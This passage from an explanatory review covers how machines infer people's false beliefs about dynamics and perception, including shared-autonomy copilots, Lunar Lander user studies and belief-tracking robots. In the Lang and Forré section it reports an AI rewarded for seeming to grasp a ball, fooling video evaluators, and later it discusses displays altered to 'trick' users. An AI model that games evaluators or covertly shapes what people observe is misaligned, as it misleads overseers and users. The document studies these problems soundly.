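|---|---|---|
| Real dynamics | $x + v$ | $v + u$ |
| User's belief | $x + v + u$ | $0$ |

A key press actually changes the velocity, and the point keeps moving. The user, much like the drone pilot, believed that a press moves the point directly and that the point then stops. Without help, this user swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred the user's belief from such failures, including the absence of inertia. But Reddy and colleagues had made this easier by building in the assumption that the dynamics were linear, which left only eight numbers to find. They acknowledged that models with more parameters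 would need better safeguards against false solutions.

The simulated users also never learned from experience. The conference reviewer who had criticised the penalty asked how a user who sees what the keys do could keep a wrong belief about them. The reviewer suggested that such a user might know the true dynamics but fail to choose the right key in time.

### Learning rewards from misguided demonstrations

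Reddy and colleagues then used the grid for inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrations were nearly optimal under the user's internal dynamics model but poor under the real dynamics. The machine first learned the user's beliefs on tasks with known rewards, then used those beliefs to infer the reward on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues scored the inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much of the true reward the plan collected.

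Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what the keys did, failed to learn the rewards. If someone keeps pressing a key that takes them away from the target, this method infers that they want to go that way. When it used the learned beliefs instead, it recovered accurate rewards.

Another reviewer thought the comparison unfair. People who badly misunderstand a system will usually adapt their rewards as well, this reviewer argued, so a machine should learn rewards and dynamics together. The published paper does include a comparison with joint learning, based on a method called SERD. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had proposed choosing the reward $R$, the agent's believed dynamics $P_A$ and the real dynamics $P$ to maximise

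$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi_{R,P_A}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_{R,P_A}$ is the policy of someone who wants $R$ and believes $P_A$. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues took the agent's beliefs to be correct, so that $P_A$ and $P$ were the same. An expert's choices could then help to fill in parts of the real dynamics that the data did not cover. If the beliefs may be wrong, however, the recorded state changes provide information only about $P$. The actions alone have to determine both $R$ and $P_A$, which is the swapped-keys problem again.

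Reddy and colleagues tested a SERD variant that allowed false beliefs, and it did better than chance but much worse than their own method. This result supports learning beliefs first when tasks with known rewards are available, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's point about people, because the simulated users had fixed rewards. A real pilot who finds the drone hard to stop might settle for landing anywhere safe, and the assumed reward would then be wrong.

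Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, provide more evidence on joint learning. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan on 14-by-14 grids. Some of these people were short-sighted or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and others were too confident, or not confident enough, that a move would succeed. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a machine obtained by planning with the rewards it had inferred:

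| What the machine assumed or learned about planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned how people plan from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planning and rewards jointly, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planning and rewards jointly, without that start | 2.6% |

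Joint learning without the near-optimal start almost completely failed to infer rewards, yet it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids, against 64 per cent for the version with that start. This is the danger Armstrong and Mindermann described, that a model can predict what people do while misidentifying what they want.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the benefits of learning biases. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the neural network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 to 98 per cent, a larger gain than learning the biases usually brought. For people who misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed, learning from known rewards did no better than whichever of the two standard assumptions suited them better. Those people still knew which way each move went, so their mistakes were much milder than those of someone using scrambled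 keys.

Joint learning can work if the assumptions are strong enough. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that looked for food in two boxes. It had to judge whether a box contained food from an unreliable colour cue, and it had slightly wrong beliefs about how often food appeared and disappeared. The method used the animal's actions to recover both these beliefs and the penalties that the animal attached to travelling and opening a box. But Wu and colleagues assumed that the animal understood the structure of the task and had only a few numbers wrong. They also fixed the reward for food at 1, which ruled out the possibility that the animal disliked food.

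### Inferring human values

In their 2018 paper, Reddy and colleagues suggested using the method to study young children's ideas about physics without asking them to explain, and to improve brain-computer interfaces for prosthetic limbs. In the closing chapter of his dissertation, Reddy proposed another use in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want. He noted that a machine that infers people's preferences has to assume something about human rationality, and that a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong preferences. He suggested that his methods for inferring people's false beliefs about the current state and about dynamics could help a machine learn a model of human irrationality from demonstrations.

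An approximate model might be enough. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a machine often inferred rewards much better by modeling the type of a person's bias, even when its strength was unknown, than by assuming noisy rationality. Modeling a pilot as underestimating inertia might therefore help a copilot, even if the size of the error were unknown.

Even a perfect model of someone's irrationality does not guarantee that a machine can infer what they want, though. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) proposes that a machine could deduce a person's preferences if it knew how they behave and how their planning departs from rationality. But Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks a perfectly rational person would act the same way whatever they wanted, so a machine that knew exactly how they plan would still learn nothing about their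 preferences.

Training tasks with known rewards are also harder to find when the aim is to learn someone's values. A machine could study people on simple tasks with obvious goals and apply what it learned to other tasks, but this assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both. Shah and colleagues relied on this assumption but called it strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who misjudges a drone's inertia may have no similar misconception about pensions.

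Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply a related idea to the people who rate an AI system's behaviour during training. Unlike the drone pilot, who is wrong about what will happen, these evaluators are wrong about what has already happened. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. This rewarded the AI for the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as feedback on what the evaluators believed they saw.

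They describe behaviour by a set of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The evaluator gives each feature $\omega$ a value $R(\omega)$. Their rating of a video $o$, and the true worth of the behaviour $\xi$ that it shows, are then

$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega), \qquad G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega)$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how far the evaluator believes the feature to be present and $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how far it really is. Suppose that grasping is the only relevant feature, and that the evaluator gives a rating of 1 to a hand that merely seems to grasp the ball. Then $\epsilon$ is 1, so the value of grasping must be 1. Since $\lambda$ is 0, the behaviour in the video was worth nothing.

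With more features, the ratings may not determine what the evaluator values. If every apparent grasp also looks smooth, the evaluator might be approving of the grasp or the smoothness. Lang and Forré proved that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. The evaluator may be wrong about many individual videos, but has to notice each kind of fault at least sometimes.

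The proposal also requires a model of what evaluators believe, and Lang and Forré have only preliminary ideas for building one. They suggest using a large pretrained model's internal representation of the behaviour for $\lambda$. For $\epsilon$, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They have not tested this, and they point out that a model can imitate a person's answers without representing the situation as that person does.

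## Does acting on inferred beliefs help people, and are they really beliefs?

Once a copilot has a model of what the pilot expects each command to do, it can use that model to correct the pilot's commands. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. At each step, the copilot predicts the next state the pilot expects the command to produce, then takes the action whose real result is closest to that state. For example, if the drone pilot releases the stick expecting an instant stop, the copilot brakes.

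In symbols, when the pilot gives the command $a^h_t$ in state $s_t$, the copilot takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(T_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^h_t)\;\|\;T^{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\right)$$

As before, $T_\phi$ is the inferred model and $T^{\text{real}}$ the real dynamics, while "arg min" picks the action that makes the quantity after it smallest. That quantity is the KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution matches another:

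$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{Q(s')}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows when outcomes that are likely under $P$ are unlikely under $Q$. Suppose the pilot releases the stick and is 90 per cent sure that the drone will have stopped a moment later. Releasing the stick actually stops it 10 per cent of the time, and pulling back stops it 80 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 1.76 for releasing the stick and 0.04 for pulling back, so the copilot pulls back.

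The copilot works without being given the pilot's goal, so it can still help if the pilot decides to land somewhere else. It requires known rewards only beforehand, to learn the pilot's belief. But unlike the learned copilot, it requires an accurate model of the real dynamics. It also doesn't evaluate outcomes, so a pilot who aims at the wrong pad will land there. And if the inferred belief is wrong, the copilot can spoil a good command. For example, it would stop the craft when a pilot who understands coasting releases the stick to glide.

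### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who played Lunar Lander for 45 episodes alone and 45 with assistance. They varied the order between players so that practice would not favour either condition.

To represent what players might believe, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics, each made up of seven numbers, including engine power and game speed. The internal dynamics model was a set of weights over these 100 settings, and the fitting algorithm searched for weights under which the players' actions would have been close to optimal.

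With assistance, players landed significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). With two conditions and 12 players, these values mean the average improvement was about three times its standard deviation across players, so the benefit was very consistent. The game was still hard with assistance, and agreement with the statement "I didn't crash" rose only from 1.17 to 3.00 out of 7.

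The craft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18. Their rating for "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their rating for "my actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but this increase was not statistically significant. So players felt that the craft did what they meant much more often, even though the copilot was replacing some of their commands.

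### Mistaken beliefs or slow reactions

The inferred model was mainly a slower version of the game. Game speed affected the results much more than the other six settings, so Reddy and colleagues also searched over speed alone, keeping the rest at their normal values. A slower game again explained people's play better than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the impression that people underestimate gravity.

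But a player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls will also fire the engine too late if they react slowly. Their actions would look more sensible in a slower game, where a delay does less harm. One conference reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues had made much the same point about the simulated users, and another asked for a more principled way to combine errors in a person's model with other failures to act well. With a model that included both a false belief and a reaction delay, Reddy and colleagues could at least have compared the two explanations.

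Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics perfectly but plan with a simplified version because they can't plan with the real one quickly enough. In that case, the inferred model would describe a planning shortcut, and the player might still give the right answer if someone asked how the craft moves.

The jump from 18 to 84 actions a minute shows that players could press keys much faster than they did when playing alone, but not that they could decide which key to press any faster, since a slower craft also gave them more time to think.

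The way the researchers fitted the model also leaves the question open. They assisted each player using a model fitted to the unassisted play of all earlier players. Afterwards, they fitted a model to that player's own unassisted episodes and confirmed that it was the same. This is a good check on the shared model, but it also means the study found no individual differences in belief. The similarity among the twelve players could come from a shared misconception about gravity or, just as easily, from the ordinary limits of human reaction time.

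Reddy and colleagues argue that because nobody can observe a player's real model, the success of the assistance gives some confidence in the inferred model. This is weak support, because a craft that responds more gently might help anyone who finds the game too fast. The study did not test a copilot that simply damped the craft's movements without a model of the player.

The study shows that assuming a slower game predicts people's actions better than assuming the real one, and that acting on this prediction helps them. It doesn't establish that the players believed the game was slower. One way to test this would be to pause the game and ask players to mark where the craft will be a second later. Players who are merely slow should mark the right place, unlike those with a false belief.

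### Beliefs that change

Players' agreement with "I improved over time" averaged 5.83 with assistance and 3.08 without, which fits poorly with the assumption that beliefs stay fixed. The models of belief were also small. Reddy and colleagues report using at most seven parameters for continuous tasks, although their simulated user without a sense of inertia had eight.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, dropped the assumption of fixed beliefs. Dragan was one of these colleagues. In their example, someone operating a robot arm for the first time believes that it has no inertia, sees it lag behind the first command, and revises the belief. They write this revision as

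$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\, x^{0:t+1},\, u_H^{0:t})$$

where $\theta_H$ is the person's internal model, $x$ the states they have seen and $u_H$ the commands they have given. The function $f_L$ describes how the person learns. The machine estimates it from people's early attempts, assuming that each action was nearly optimal given what the person believed at that moment. To make the calculation feasible, Tian and colleagues approximated the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic.

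A robot with such a model can choose movements that help the person learn how it works. Tian and colleagues found in a study with a real seven-jointed arm that this could make people better operators, though they call influencing human learning an open problem.

Internal-to-real dynamics transfer may have the opposite effect on learning. If the copilot brakes whenever the drone pilot releases the stick, the pilot never sees the drone coast and has no reason to doubt that it stops on its own. A better copilot would therefore leave the pilot less prepared to fly without it.

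### Changing what the user sees

A pilot can also be wrong about where the drone is now, for example because the video feed is delayed. For such errors, *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) proposed assistive state estimation, which changes the display and leaves the user's commands alone. *Seminar* (Stojic, 2020), which announced a talk by Reddy, described this method and the earlier one as "making the real world feel more like their internal model".

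The assistant first estimates the current state from the true observations. It then chooses the display that should lead the user to the same estimate:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \arg\min_{\tilde{o}\in\Omega} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(b(s_t\mid o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})\;\|\;\hat{b}_H(s_t\mid \tilde{o}_{0:t-1},\tilde{o},a_{0:t-1})\right)$$

$\Omega$ is the set of possible displays, and $b$ is the assistant's estimate based on the true observations $o$ and the user's past actions $a$. The term $\hat{b}_H$ is the assistant's prediction of what the user would conclude from the altered observations $\tilde{o}$. Suppose a pilot judges every tilt to be half of what the indicator shows. When the craft tilts by 10 degrees, the assistant sets the indicator to 20, and the pilot concludes the tilt is 10.

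The assistant can learn how a user interprets the display much as the 2018 method learned beliefs about dynamics. After each attempt, the user states what they were trying to do. The assistant then searches for an interpretation of the display under which the user's actions would have made sense. It does not need to know the task while helping.

Twelve people each tried four tasks:

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant changed | Test result |
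|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | They saw one row of pixels at a time | The order of the rows | F(1,5452) = 7.97 |
| Driving a simulated car | The video kept freezing for five steps at a time | Frozen frames, which it replaced with predicted ones | F(1,11) = 41.01 |
| Finding a place on a grid | Their map left out some objects | Which nearby object it mentioned | F(1,11) = 18.02 |
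| Keeping the lander level | They seemed to underestimate slight tilts | The angle of the tilt indicator | F(1,11) = 6.30 |

All four differences were statistically significant. In the digit task, Reddy and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.2 per cent with assistance and 71.7 per cent for the "unassisted" user, but the second figure appears to be mislabelled and almost certainly belongs to a random order of rows. Their test compared the assistant's choice of rows with a random order, whereas unassisted users saw the rows from top to bottom. They also describe the advantage over the top-to-bottom order as substantial and the gap between 74.2 and 71.7 as not substantial. Reddy repeats this wording in his dissertation.

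The driving task shows that an assistant can be wrong about what people believe and still help them. The assistant assumed that users treated every frame as live, and it helped them a great deal. But the users knew about the delay. Without assistance, they gave an average of 6.83 out of 7 to the statement that they could tell the picture was sometimes delayed. They could not adjust to it, and steered as if the picture were current. The slower game inferred from Lunar Lander play may also be a useful model that doesn't match what players believed.

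In the navigation task, the researchers gave users maps that left out some objects, so that they could check what the assistant had learned about the users' knowledge. Users worked out their position from messages such as "there is a computer directly in front of you". The assistant correctly inferred that messages about objects missing from the maps were useless to them. An untrained version, which assumed that users knew where everything was, kept mentioning those objects. For helpful guidance, users gave average ratings of 5.50 to the untrained version, 6.00 to no assistance, and 6.92 to the trained version. The difference between the untrained version and no assistance was not significant.

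The trained version always came last, so practice may have contributed to its results. Reddy and colleagues think practice contributed little, because performance jumped when this version was introduced instead of rising steadily.

Players also got assistance last in the lander task, and the result is harder to interpret. The researchers made the craft's body hard to see, so players relied on the tilt indicator. The assistant learned to exaggerate the displayed tilt, by a different amount for each player, and players kept the craft more level. Reddy and colleagues suggest that players may have been underestimating the tilt, but a larger movement of the indicator is also easier to notice and may prompt a quicker response. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvements, because they could measure beliefs only in simulated users.

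An altered display can mislead if the model behind it is wrong. If the indicator shows a 10-degree tilt as 20 degrees, a pilot who reads it accurately might overcorrect. Bad information can greatly reduce success in such tasks. In a simulated house, a simulated user reached the goal in 2 per cent of attempts with random guidance, compared with 73 per cent with ordinary guidance and 100 per cent with the assistant's guidance.

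*Assisted Perception* says its approach should "trick" people into the correct estimate (the quotation marks are the paper's). The intention is benign, but users can't easily check the result because the display is their main evidence about the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) provides a formal model for studying this kind of influence, where what the human observes depends on both the state of the world and the AI assistant's actions.

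### Telling people what they have missed

Several recent systems deal with a simpler kind of false belief, about where things are. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), Kolb, Garg and colleagues built a robot that follows a person around a house and keeps one map of where objects are and another of where the person thinks they are. Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates the route they have taken and which objects they could have seen on the way, then updates the second map. If an object that matters for the person's next activity has moved without their noticing, the robot tells them.

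This robot infers beliefs from what a person has had the chance to see, whereas Reddy and colleagues infer them from what a person does. The robot's method therefore doesn't assume that people act sensibly, but it does assume that they notice and remember whatever is in view. It would not detect the drone pilot's mistake, since people can watch objects move for years and still misjudge inertia.

In a simulated house, the robot's estimates of where the person believed objects to be were off by about 0.36 metres on average. A language model then chose which objects to mention. With the most cautious instructions, 77 per cent of its choices were relevant to the activity, but it left out 59 per cent of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but they measured its accuracy only in simulation, where the person had perfect perception. They point out that nobody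 has yet collected data on what real people are aware of in a home or workplace.

A robot can also correct a false belief by acting. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for robots that reason about people's beliefs, David leaves a mug on the table and Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is away. When David comes back and looks for it, the robot should fetch the mug and hand it to him.

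*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns this benchmark into a live simulation in which the robot must also choose when to act. The system keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it to be, and the robot acts on a mismatch only when it hinders the person. If David is wrong about where the apple is, the robot does nothing until he looks for the apple and his mistake stops him from finding it. Then it fetches the apple for him.

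The system completed 14.36 per cent of tasks, but none without the table of beliefs. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in the test, completed 3.80 per cent, though newer models have since overtaken it. The system almost never interfered when people didn't need help, but when they did, it stepped in at the right time in only about 36 per cent of cases.

All of these systems treat the machine's model of the world as correct. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider that the robot's model may be the wrong one. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When it fails to do something, the user can ask why, and a language model searches the robot's records for the reason, such as an object the robot has not detected or a drawer it has recorded as open.

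The user can then object, for example by saying that the drawer is closed. The robot either corrects its record or suggests moving the wheelchair to get a better view. It doesn't need a complete model of the user, because it can tell from the question what the user expected. But the user can correct only facts about the current scene, and teaching the robot a new skill or a new kind of object usually takes an expert.

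When there is time to talk, telling people has clear advantages over silent adjustment, because they learn something they can use again and can object if the machine is wrong. A pilot whose copilot silently changes a command or a display may not know there is anything to object to.

But a conversation is too slow for a game that runs at 50 frames a second, and information helps only people who can act on it. Replacing the frozen video frames helped the drivers, but reminding them of the delay would not have kept the car on the road, because they already knew about it.
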